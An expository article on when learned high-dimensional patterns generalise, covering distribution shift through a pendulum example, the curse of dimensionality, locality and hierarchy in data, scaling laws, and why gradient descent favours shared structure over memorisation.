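# When Learned High-Dimensional Patterns Generalise: Stable Processes and Distribution Shift

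## What a learned pattern is and what it means for it to generalise

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's accuracy on cases that were not in the data it learned from. A spam filter generalises if it catches spam written after it was trained. Large models can generalise on inputs with hundreds to millions of variables, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a long document, or the temperature and pressure at every point of a global grid. Such inputs are high-dimensional, and two of them are hardly ever identical, so a model that works on new inputs must have learned something they share with the old ones.

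The data-generating process is whatever produces the data, such as the atmosphere, a physical device or people writing text. It produces some kinds of cases more often than others, and the training distribution is the set of probabilities with which it produced the kinds in the training data. A model learns a pattern from those data, meaning a relation between many input variables and an outcome, or among the variables themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* illustrates this with a chart on which the data points are dots and the pattern is a line through them. Training looks for a line that fits both the existing dots and new ones. A wiggly line through every existing dot fits those dots perfectly but fits new ones badly. This is roughly what happens in memorisation, when a model reproduces individual training examples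 without capturing the structure they share. The wiggle is easy to see on a chart with two axes, but a pattern in a million variables can't be charted this way, so we can tell which kind of line the model has found only by testing it on new data.

### A filmed pendulum

A camera films a pendulum, a weight swinging on a string with negligible friction. Each black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels holds 10,000 numbers, but the string's angle and angular velocity (how fast, and in which direction, the angle is changing) are enough to determine the pendulum's future motion. These two numbers make up its state.

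In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used colour videos of this sort at 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers per frame. They point out that a single frame contains far more information than needed but doesn't show how fast the weight is moving. They therefore gave their neural network two consecutive frames and trained it to predict the next two. The network was not given the angle or velocity directly. Video alone is still enough to estimate roughly how many numbers the state needs (its intrinsic dimension). *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports an estimate of 2.17 for the single pendulum, against a true value of 2.

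A rule determines how the pendulum moves from each state to the next. Here it is Newton's rule that the angular acceleration equals −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle, g the strength of gravity and L the length of the string. The angle is part of the state because it changes over time, while g and L are part of the rule because they are constant.

Suppose a model must predict the period, the time of one full swing there and back, after training only on films of swings under 10 degrees. The textbook formula for small swings, T₀ = 2π√(L/g), does not include the size of the swing, so the model can do very well by learning a single constant. It will be slightly wrong, because wider swings take longer. Lima and Arun's *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* gives a correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, which multiplies T₀ by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the largest angle of the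 swing in radians. At 10 degrees this adds about 0.2%. For a string one metre long, the true period is 2.010 seconds and the model's constant is 2.006. Someone with a stopwatch would barely notice the difference, because the typical stopwatch error is 0.1%, according to Lima and Arun.

This pattern generalises by any ordinary test. The model will correctly predict a hundred more filmed swings under 10 degrees, including swings from starting angles it never saw. These cases are in-distribution, meaning that cases of their kind are reasonably common under the training distribution. The model fails when the weight is released with the string horizontal, at 90 degrees. The small-swing value is then 15.3% shorter than the true period by Lima and Arun's figures, so the true period is about 18% longer than the model's constant. The one-metre pendulum now takes 2.37 seconds per swing, and after ten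 swings the model is off by more than three and a half seconds. A 90-degree swing is out-of-distribution, meaning that cases like it are absent or extremely rare under the training distribution.

### In and out of distribution are relative to the training data

A 90-degree swing is outside the distribution of one particular set of films, but a different set could have included it. Likewise, whether a benchmark's images are out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects ImageNet-C, an older benchmark that added blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. The damage was new to models trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of mostly clean pictures. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the open web have already seen plenty of blurred and noisy ones, so their better scores on ImageNet-C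 may reflect a smaller gap between training and test data rather than a greater ability to handle unfamiliar images.

It can be hard to say where the distribution ends for models trained on much of the web. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, calls the boundary ill-defined in these cases. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small, known training set. Its researchers trained a language model from scratch on machine-written stories that they did not expect to contain any spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typos added, which were new to that model. Few people who use a large commercial model know its training data this well, so claims that such a model handles "unseen" material deserve some caution.

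A model can also generalise to some kinds of new cases and not to others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested language models on several out-of-distribution test sets during additional training. After allowing for performance on familiar data, they found no general tendency for a model that did well on one set to do well on another. Whether scores on two sets rose together or moved in opposite directions depended strongly on the model. The claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which cases. The pendulum model, for example, generalises to new swings under 10 degrees but not to wide ones.

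### Changed inputs and changed rules

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or range, but the rule linking input to outcome stays the same. In a concept shift, that rule changes.

Covariate shift changes P(x), the probabilities of the inputs x, but not P(y|x), the probabilities of each outcome y given the input. Concept shift changes P(y|x). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed similar definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding that researchers used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They quote one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x). Their own definition of concept shift requires P(x) to stay fixed. More recent work, such as Chen and Xia's *General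 Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), treats the two as components of a shift that may well occur together.

The 90-degree swing is a covariate shift, because gravity, the string and the equation of motion are the same and only the range of angles has changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives another example, in which a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The animals look different in the cartoons, but what counts as a cat or a dog hasn't changed.

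Lengthening the string is a concept shift because the same angle and velocity now lead to a different next state. *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012) notes that the period is a function of the length alone multiplied by a function of the amplitude alone, so the effects of changing the length and changing the amplitude can be separated. Doubling the length increases the period by about 41% at every amplitude.

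You can't tell from the size of an error which kind of shift caused it. If the string is made 39% longer and the swings stay under 10 degrees, the period is again about 18% above the model's constant, just as it was for the wide swing on the old string. But the two shifts need different remedies. After the wide swing, the old films are still correct, and the model only needs more films added to them. After the change of string, the old films show a pendulum of the wrong length, and the more weight the model gives them, the worse it will do. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) holds that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and that after such a change a model has to learn again, possibly from new labelled examples.

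Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables are in the model's inputs. If string length is one of them, and the training films include strings of many lengths, then a longer string is just an unusual input and the shift is a covariate shift. The rule appears to change when something that affects the outcome changes but is missing from the inputs. Much of what looks like concept shift in markets or medicine may have this cause, though knowing this helps little if nobody can measure the missing variable.

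The other complication is that data cannot show whether a rule has changed in a region where there were no data before. In Chen and Xia's more precise version, the data do not determine P(y|x) for inputs that have zero probability under the training distribution, so there is no definite answer to whether it differs from the new P(y|x). We can be confident that the pendulum's rule at 90 degrees was the same all along, but that confidence comes from Newtonian mechanics, not from films of small swings.

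### Repeated states and repeated rules

People often explain successful prediction by saying that history repeats itself. The phrase covers two quite different situations.

A frictionless pendulum released from 8 degrees returns to the same state once every period. A model could store one complete swing as a table, with each state next to its successor, and predict the motion indefinitely by lookup, because the same states recur. If the pendulum is instead released from 25 degrees, it moves faster at the bottom of its arc than it did before, and the table has no entry for that state. The same equation of motion still applies to the new states.

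In February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell made much the same distinction in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. He accepted as beyond dispute that the same causes always have the same effects, but thought this was of little use in a world where "the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice". He added that the exact date and place of an event might be among its causes, in which case experience would be worth nothing. Science relies instead on the weaker principle that like causes have like effects. This principle holds only if the rule linking causes to effects does not depend on the date, and if small differences in the causes make only small differences in the effects.

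Maxwell thought the second requirement held for the larger motions of the solar system but failed in many other places. He expected the failures to multiply very quickly as the number of variables grew. A repeating rule makes learning possible, but it doesn't make everything predictable. Suppose we replace the pendulum's string with a stiff rod and stand it almost upright, with the weight at the top. A difference in angle too small to film will decide whether it falls left or right. The rule has not changed, so a model that has learned it will still predict the next instant well, but it may fail to predict where the weight will be in ten seconds.

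In high-dimensional data, whole states rarely repeat. If camera noise moves each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image between just two neighbouring brightness levels, even a motionless pendulum has 2^10,000 possible images, and filming it would practically never produce the same one twice. Long-run averages may still repeat, in processes that statisticians call stationary. If models generalise in such settings, they must be relying on the rule, or on parts of the situation that recur even though the whole does not.

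### Three conditions

Whether a learned pattern will hold on new data depends on three conditions. The process that generates the data must keep following the same rule. The training data must cover the kinds of case that will recur and matter in use. And the learner must tend to find the recurring structure rather than other solutions that fit the training data equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. Any of these conditions can fail for a particular process, data set or learner.

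None of the three is enough on its own. The pendulum model failed at 90 degrees even though the rule had not changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues) concludes more generally that a fixed rule is a rather weak assumption, which does not remove the need for others. Coverage is not enough on its own either. A model trained on ten thousand swings of every width up to 90 degrees will be wrong about swings of all those widths once the string's length changes.

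The learner's preference is the least obvious of the three. Imagine a learner that stores every frame with its successor and answers only when a new frame matches a stored one exactly. The string never changes and the films cover every angle, but noise prevents any exact match, so the learner never answers. A preference for simple patterns would solve this problem. infinitefaculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* surveys evidence that neural networks have roughly this preference, since they learn structure that many examples share faster than the quirks of single ones.

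Simplicity can also mislead. A constant period is the simplest pattern that fits swings under 10 degrees, but it failed on wider ones. Bernoulli's formula differs from the constant by less than 0.2% on the small swings, which is close to the limit of what a stopwatch can detect. At 90 degrees, the formula underestimates the true period by only about 2%, while the constant underestimates it by 15%. The training data barely distinguish the two, so the model's error on wide swings depends on which one the learner tends to choose.

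How much the training data must cover depends on how much the learner already knows. A learner that had the pendulum equation and lacked only the value of g/L could work out that value from small swings, then predict the 90-degree period correctly without having seen any wide swings. Nobody has an equation to build in for photographs or written language, so learning their patterns depends far more on the data.

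## What repeats in high-dimensional data when whole situations do not

A pendulum has only two state variables, so a few films of small swings will contain states close to every state in a new small swing. A model can predict what follows a new state by averaging what followed the most similar recorded states. This stops working with hundreds of variables, because even the most similar recorded state is usually not very similar.

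### The curse of dimensionality

In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out how fast error can fall as training data grows, assuming only that the function being learned is smooth. Let d be the number of input variables, n the number of training examples and s the smoothness, which is roughly how many bounded derivatives the function has. The best achievable squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 1, the function's slope is limited, but it may otherwise bend anywhere. Halving the error then takes 4 times the data when d = 2, 64 times when d = 10, and about 2 × 10^15 times when d = 100. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality, and images usually have far more than 100 variables.

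Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, trace the problem to the distance between neighbouring data points, which shrinks only as P^(−1/d) for P points in d dimensions. Halving that distance in 50 dimensions takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many points.

Weather forecasters ran into the same obstacle with an old method, which was to search the records for a day whose weather map matched today's and see what came next. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that it would take about 10^30 years of records to find two maps of the Northern Hemisphere that match to within observational error. Records of ordinary length contain usable matches only for small areas, or for two or three main features of the map. AI weather models train on a few decades of records, so they can't be relying on matches between whole maps.

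Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked how often a new case lies between old ones, meaning inside the convex hull of the training data. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

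Real images also fall outside the hull of the training data more often as the number of dimensions grows. Balestriero and his co-authors took a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

This rules out the idea that networks succeed because new cases lie between old ones in this geometric sense. But new cases can fall outside the hull without being out-of-distribution, as a fresh photograph from the same collection does, since it is in-distribution by construction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation, noting that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so new points tend to fall outside the hull even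 when nothing has shifted. How far outside they fall also matters, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant yet limited.

Whether a new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. Balestriero and his co-authors also placed data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull. Yet a learner with closely spaced points along such a curve could easily fill in the gaps.

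Stone's formula applies to a learner that can assume only smoothness. Images, weather and text have more structure, and a learner that exploits it needs far less data.

### Few directions of variation

The pendulum videos had an intrinsic dimension of only 2. In such data, the pixels vary together in ways that recur. Whenever the weight moves, the same groups of pixels darken and lighten in the same order. A network needs to learn the outcome only along these few directions of change.

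Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of photographs, but researchers can estimate it from the distances between images. In d-dimensional data, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d, so doubling the radius multiplies that number by 4 on a surface and by about a million in 20 dimensions. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method of this kind on standard image collections and estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. To check the method on images of known dimension, they used an image generator to make pictures of basenji dogs, varying only 10 of its 128 input numbers, and the estimates settled around 10.

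They then trained classifiers to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. As they raised the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more examples to reach a given error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side while holding the intrinsic dimension fixed had little or no effect. Collections of real photographs with a higher estimated dimension were generally harder to learn, but some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples.

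These estimates are uncertain. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a newer method that infers the dimension from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It reports 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the nearest-neighbour figures as severe underestimates. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) traces one source of error to differences in overall amplitude between samples, which are similar to differences in contrast between photographs. On artificial data with such differences and a true dimension of 70, DANCo, the most accurate of the ten estimators compared on clean data, gave about 23, or about 67 after a correction. On ImageNet's koala images, the same correction raised the estimate from 25 to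 45. Evening out the images' contrast raised it to about 70, with or without the correction.

Even the low estimates of dimension are too high to explain why networks learn. With s = 1, Stone's formula implies that halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data at 26 dimensions, and nearly 6 million times as much at 43. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the measured dimension of images is too large for learning at the sample sizes people use.

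Greater smoothness could make up the difference, since the formula depends on the ratio of d to s. But a function on 43-dimensional data would need more than 21 bounded derivatives to be as easy to learn as a two-variable function with s = 1. Cagnetta and colleagues consider such numbers unrealistic. They also argue that even more favourable numbers would not explain the success of deep networks. Kernel methods, an older family of learners, predict by weighing training examples according to a measure of similarity that stays fixed during training. They can already exploit smoothness and low dimension, yet deep networks do much better on many benchmarks, so some other structure must account for the gap.

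### Locality

A patch of three by three black-and-white pixels has only 512 possible patterns, while an image of 32 by 32 such pixels has 2^1024. Small patches therefore recur constantly in images that are new as a whole. This helps if the problem is local, meaning that the outcome is a sum of contributions from small patches:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here each xᵢ is a patch of t neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network suits such problems because each unit in its first layer takes input from only a small window of the image. The amount of data the network needs depends on t rather than on the size of the image. By Stone's formula with s = 1, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data for a function of nine pixels and 2^513 times as much for an unrestricted function of 1,024 pixels.

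In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) analysed convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics is tractable. He showed that they can overcome the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, by adapting to its spatial scale. Van den Dool's small-area weather matches also rely on locality.

Locality does not fully answer the objection about kernel methods. Infinitely wide networks of the kind Favero analysed behave as kernel methods, so a kernel that compares small patches also benefits from locality. A sum over separate patches also cannot express anything that depends on how distant patches relate. For example, it could detect two shoes in a photograph but not whether they match.

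### Symmetry and shared weights

An edge or an eye can appear anywhere in a photograph and still look much the same. A convolutional network exploits this by using the same weights at every position, so if the image shifts, the output shifts with it, a property called translational equivariance. A 32-by-32 image has 900 positions for a three-by-three window. With shared weights, one image therefore supplies 900 examples for a single small set of weights, instead of one example for each of 900 sets. The windows overlap, so the true gain is less than 900-fold, but it can still be large.

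Sharing weights helps only to the extent that the symmetry holds. In passport photographs, an eye near the bottom edge indicates a problem, and a network that ignores position will miss it.

### How image generators recombine patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, tested how far locality and shared weights alone can explain what a trained network produces. A diffusion model generates an image from pure noise by removing a little of the noise at each step. In the ideal version, the current image moves towards each training image in proportion to the probability that it is a noisy version of that image. As it gets closer to one training image, that image's probability rises, so it moves towards that image more strongly until it becomes an exact copy. An ideal model would therefore only reproduce its training data, which real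 models mostly don't do.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best a model can do when its architecture prevents it from reaching this ideal. With shared weights alone, the model can produce only training images shifted to new positions. With locality alone, each pixel depends only on the patch around it, so distant parts of the picture can come from different training images, but each patch must keep its original position. With both, any patch from any training image can appear anywhere, and the number of possible pictures grows exponentially.

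Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal model can generate only those two. A local model with three-by-three windows can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. Many pictures meet this condition, and none contains anything locally that was absent from the training data.

The theory can also predict individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained convolutional network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. For the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images, the median r² (the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for) was between 0.94 and 0.96. The only quantity they fitted to the networks was the window size at each stage of generation.

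The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and so did the formula. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are. The whole garment can therefore have the wrong number of legs even though each small patch resembles patches in the training pictures.

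On a collection of celebrity faces, one of the two network types better matched the version of the theory without shared weights. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that collection, and the network had apparently learned to use position. The theory's fit was weaker for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image directly. The median r² for that network was 0.77, against 0.48 for a baseline that could only copy training images. In many cases the network seemed to assemble a coherent object from the patches that the local theory predicted.

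These results are strong evidence that small convolutional generators work by recombining patches. They are weaker evidence about how large commercial generators work, which use attention and train on far more varied pictures. The formula also needs the entire training set as an input. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) looks for a simpler description in which only a few parameters represent the training data.

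### Hierarchy

A photograph of a person shows a face and a body, the face has eyes and a mouth, and an eye is made of edges. At each level, a few parts combine according to rules that recur across images, even when the complete arrangement is new. A deep network can learn the small combinations in its early layers and build larger ones from them. This lets it handle relations between distant parts, which a sum over patches can't express.

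To measure how much data this takes, Cagnetta and colleagues designed an artificial classification problem called the Random Hierarchy Model. It has five parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n_c | number of classes | 4 |
| L | number of levels | 10 |
| s | number of parts that each feature splits into | 2 |
| m | number of alternative ways to write each feature | 4 |
| v | number of different features at each level | 4 |

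The model generates each input from a class label. It picks one of the m strings that stand for that class at random and replaces the label with it. Each string contains s features, and the model replaces each feature with a string of s lower-level features in the same way, for L levels in total. The learner receives only the label and the final string, which has s^L symbols. Strings that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and no string stands for two different features. The researchers draw the lists of synonyms at random once and keep them fixed.

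With the example values, each input is a string of 1,024 symbols from a four-letter alphabet. There are 16 possible pairs of letters, and four pairs stand for each feature at the next level up. A 16-entry table can translate the pairs into features, which shortens the string to 512 symbols. After ten such tables, only the class label remains. The complete rule therefore has 160 table entries, although there are 4^1024 possible inputs, or about 10^616.

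In experiments, deep networks reached a test error below a tenth of that of random guessing once they had about n_c m^L training examples. In the example this is 4 × 4^10 = 4,194,304, so about four million examples would be enough to classify practically any of the 10^616 inputs. Because the input length is s^L, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the length, and here it is four times the length squared.

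The number follows from how much data it takes to detect that two strings are synonyms. Suppose you count how often a given pair of letters appears at a given position in each class. Synonymous pairs have the same class frequencies because they stand for the same feature, while other pairs usually have slightly different ones. The typical relative size of that difference is about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2), or 1/256 in the example. Each count also has random error. About P/(n_c m v) of the P training examples belong to a given class and contain the given pair at the given position, so the relative error is about (P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2). Setting this error equal to the typical difference gives P = n_c m^L. In the example, one input in 64 contributes to each count, and it takes 65,536 contributions to detect a difference of 1/256.

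The networks did learn synonyms. The researchers replaced pairs in the input with synonyms and measured how much the activity inside the network changed. From the second layer on, the activity became insensitive to these swaps at the same training set size at which the test error dropped. When the researchers altered the rules so that no pair gave any hint about the class, even deep networks did little better than chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. So even when data is hierarchical, its small parts must correlate with the outcome for the networks to generalise.

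This better answers the objection about kernel methods. With v = 4, the example inputs fill the whole space of possible strings, so their dimension isn't low. Changing one letter can change the class, so the rule isn't smooth, and the class depends on every letter. Deep networks nevertheless avoided the curse of dimensionality by learning new features layer by layer. Two-layer networks did not, and had to train on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which a network keeps essentially the features it started with, as a kernel method does.

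The four-million figure is an extrapolation. The experiments used hierarchies only a few levels deep, and the counting argument assumes m is large. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes the m^L scaling as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and aims to prove that deep networks can learn these problems efficiently.

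### Evidence from real images and text

Photographs have no list of synonyms, so the formula is hard to apply to them. Cagnetta and his co-authors tried it on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gave a requirement of about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these numbers of levels and synonyms because those values seemed reasonable, and one more level would multiply the result by 5 to 15.

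Looking inside trained networks gives more direct evidence. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) examines how a 152-layer network groups ImageNet photographs at successive layers. By layer 34, the network had discarded much of the input structure irrelevant to classification, and the images formed a single cluster. At layer 97 there were two clusters, one of animals and one of objects. Clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140, and similar classes remained close together. This shows that the network arranges categories in a hierarchy, but not whether it also assembles each object from parts, as in the Random Hierarchy Model.

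Favero studied that question using diffusion models. He modelled data with the same kind of tree-like grammars and showed that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only polynomially with the length of the data. The theory also predicts a phase transition, or abrupt change, during generation, which he found in both image and text models. This supports the idea that natural data are built hierarchically, because there would be no obvious reason to expect such a change if the data consisted only of local patches.

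Language models improve as a power law in the amount of training data, but until recently nobody could derive the exponent from the text itself. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does so from two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens as the distance n between them grows, which is roughly as n^(−β). The second is how much uncertainty about the next token remains given the previous n tokens. The part of this uncertainty that more context can remove falls roughly as n^(−γ).

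The derivation again compares a signal with sampling error. With P tokens of training data, the random error in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect the correlation at distance n only if its size, n^(−β), is larger than this error, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this length for n in n^(−γ) shows that the removable error falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

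For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they obtained an exponent of 0.141. At these rates, halving the removable error takes about 42 times the data for the stories and about 136 times for Wikipedia. That is a lot of data, but far less than learning an arbitrary function of dozens of tokens would require.

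The researchers then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions over most of the range they tested. However, the predictions depend partly on the models. Long contexts almost never recur exactly, so nobody can find γ by counting them, and the researchers instead estimated it from the errors of their best-trained models. Models of several different designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is mainly a property of the text.

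The derivation also assumes that once a correlation is detectable, the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. The researchers found support for this in their deep networks but expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would face the curse of dimensionality as the context grows. In their tests, the useful context reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions of tokens, and it is not yet clear whether the same exponents hold at that scale.

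## Why training finds the recurring structure instead of memorising examples

Recurring parts make generalisation possible, but a network doesn't have to use them. Large networks usually have enough weights to memorise their whole training set, and a network that did so would fit the training data as well as one that had learned the structure.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can easily memorise their training examples. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it correctly classified all the training images and 86% of the test images. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings, it still reached 100% on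 the training images but only 9.8% on the test images, which is chance level for ten classes. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network learned random labels from 1,000 categories for 95% of about a million images.

This was awkward for the classical theory of generalisation, which relies on capacity, meaning how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory guarantees training error is close to true error only for classes of limited capacity, and that the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. A network that can fit any labelling of its training images has too much capacity for a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' title overstates the conflict a little, since the old theorems are still true but too loose to help. But capacity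 was identical in the two CIFAR-10 runs, so it can't explain why one network generalised and the other didn't.

Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, doesn't explain it either. The 86% came from a network trained without any. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised it to only 89%.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal and memorised the random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that even when all the labels are random, a network's weights come to align with the main directions in which the images vary, which can speed up later training on other images.

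### How shared structure adds up across examples

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the total error. The adjustment sums contributions from the training examples, so a weight that helps with many examples changes faster than a weight that helps with one.

A small linear model shows the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a label of +1 or −1. Every example has a shared feature s, which equals its label, and a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The model predicts

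ws + vᵢ

for example i, where w is the weight on the shared feature and vᵢ the weight on the private one. All weights start at zero. At the first step, all 1,000 examples contribute to w with the same sign, while only one contributes to each vᵢ. The shared weight therefore grows 1,000 times as fast as any private weight, and it keeps this lead because the same remaining errors drive both. Training ends with w at 0.999, and the private weights supply the missing 0.001.

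A new example has the shared feature but none of the private features seen in training, so the model predicts 0.999 times the correct label. Gradient descent does not reach the solution that sets w to zero and every vᵢ to its label, which would fit the training data just as well but predict zero for every new example.

If the labels are random, the contributions to w mostly cancel, so the private weights have to fit the labels almost entirely on their own. Training then takes about 1,000 times as long in this model. Real networks slowed down far less in the random-label experiments, so they must have faster ways to memorise than this model allows.

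The same reasoning applies to solutions built from several layers. infinitefaculty describes work by Saxe and Sodhani in which the solution a network can learn fastest tends to dominate. A solution that serves many examples or tasks is learned faster because it gets more frequent and more consistent updates. These learning dynamics can be calculated exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reviews results showing that these networks learn the correlations between inputs and outputs one component at a time, strongest first. A regularity that many examples share forms a strong component, while random labels spread the same total signal over many weak components, each of which the network learns slowly.

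Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and linear structure before nonlinear structure. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. The term covers several measures of simplicity, and Simon and colleagues say it is an open problem whether deep networks minimise any single one of them.

### Fitting noise without much harm

The linear model also shows how benign overfitting can happen, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The shared weight receives 900 contributions in one direction and 100 in the other, so it ends at 800/1,001, or about 0.80. The private weights make up the difference for every example, so the model reproduces all the training labels, including the wrong ones. On a new example it predicts about 0.80 times the correct label, which still has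 the right sign.

Many weak features can have the same effect as private features, which real data don't have. If each example has d weak features with random values of variance 1/d, their squares add up to about 1. When d is a million, the weak features of one example are almost uncorrelated with those of any other. The model can fit the wrong labels by changing a million weights very slightly, and the effects of these changes almost cancel out on a new example. The typical remaining effect on the prediction is 0.6 × √(n/(d − n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and 0.6 is the standard deviation of the label noise. For a million weak features this is about 0.02, far too small to change the sign of a prediction of 0.80.

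Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would set w to 800/(1,000 + λ) if fitted to the shared feature alone with a penalty of λ. The private features therefore have the same effect on w as a ridge penalty of 1, even though training includes no explicit penalty.

The number of weak features matters a great deal:

| Weak features | All training labels fitted? | Typical leftover on a new example | New examples misclassified |
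|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 0.20 | under 0.01% |
| 900 | no | 1.8 | about a third |
| 1,100 | yes | 1.9 | about a third |
| 10,000 | yes | 0.20 | under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | yes | 0.02 | practically none |

In double descent, test error rises as the number of features approaches the number of examples, then falls as the number of features grows further. Near 1,000 features, where the two numbers are about equal, there is little or no choice about how to fit the noise, and the fit needs very large weights. With many more features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent started from zero ends at the set with the smallest weights.

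*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989 and shows it in both a linear model and a deep image classifier. Wilson explains the second fall in test error through effective dimension, the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where α is a constant and the λᵢ are the curvatures of the training loss in different directions of weight space. A direction adds nearly one to the sum if its curvature is far above α and nearly zero if it is far below. Past the peak in test error, larger models have a lower effective dimension, so the data sharply determine fewer of their weights.

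Benign overfitting can still cause errors near the memorised examples. If one of the 100 mislabelled examples turns up again, the linear model will repeat the wrong label. When a well-known brainteaser is altered to have an easier answer, language models often give the memorised answer to the original, and infinitefaculty suggests a similar explanation. Memorisation can also help. A penguin is unlike other birds in many ways, and a model that stores it as an exception doesn't have to distort what it has learned about the rest.

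### What compression bounds guarantee

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. His running example is a very high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits them with a straight line because higher-order terms are penalised more, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this penalty a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions without ruling any out. The Gaussian process, another older method, reproduces the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels.

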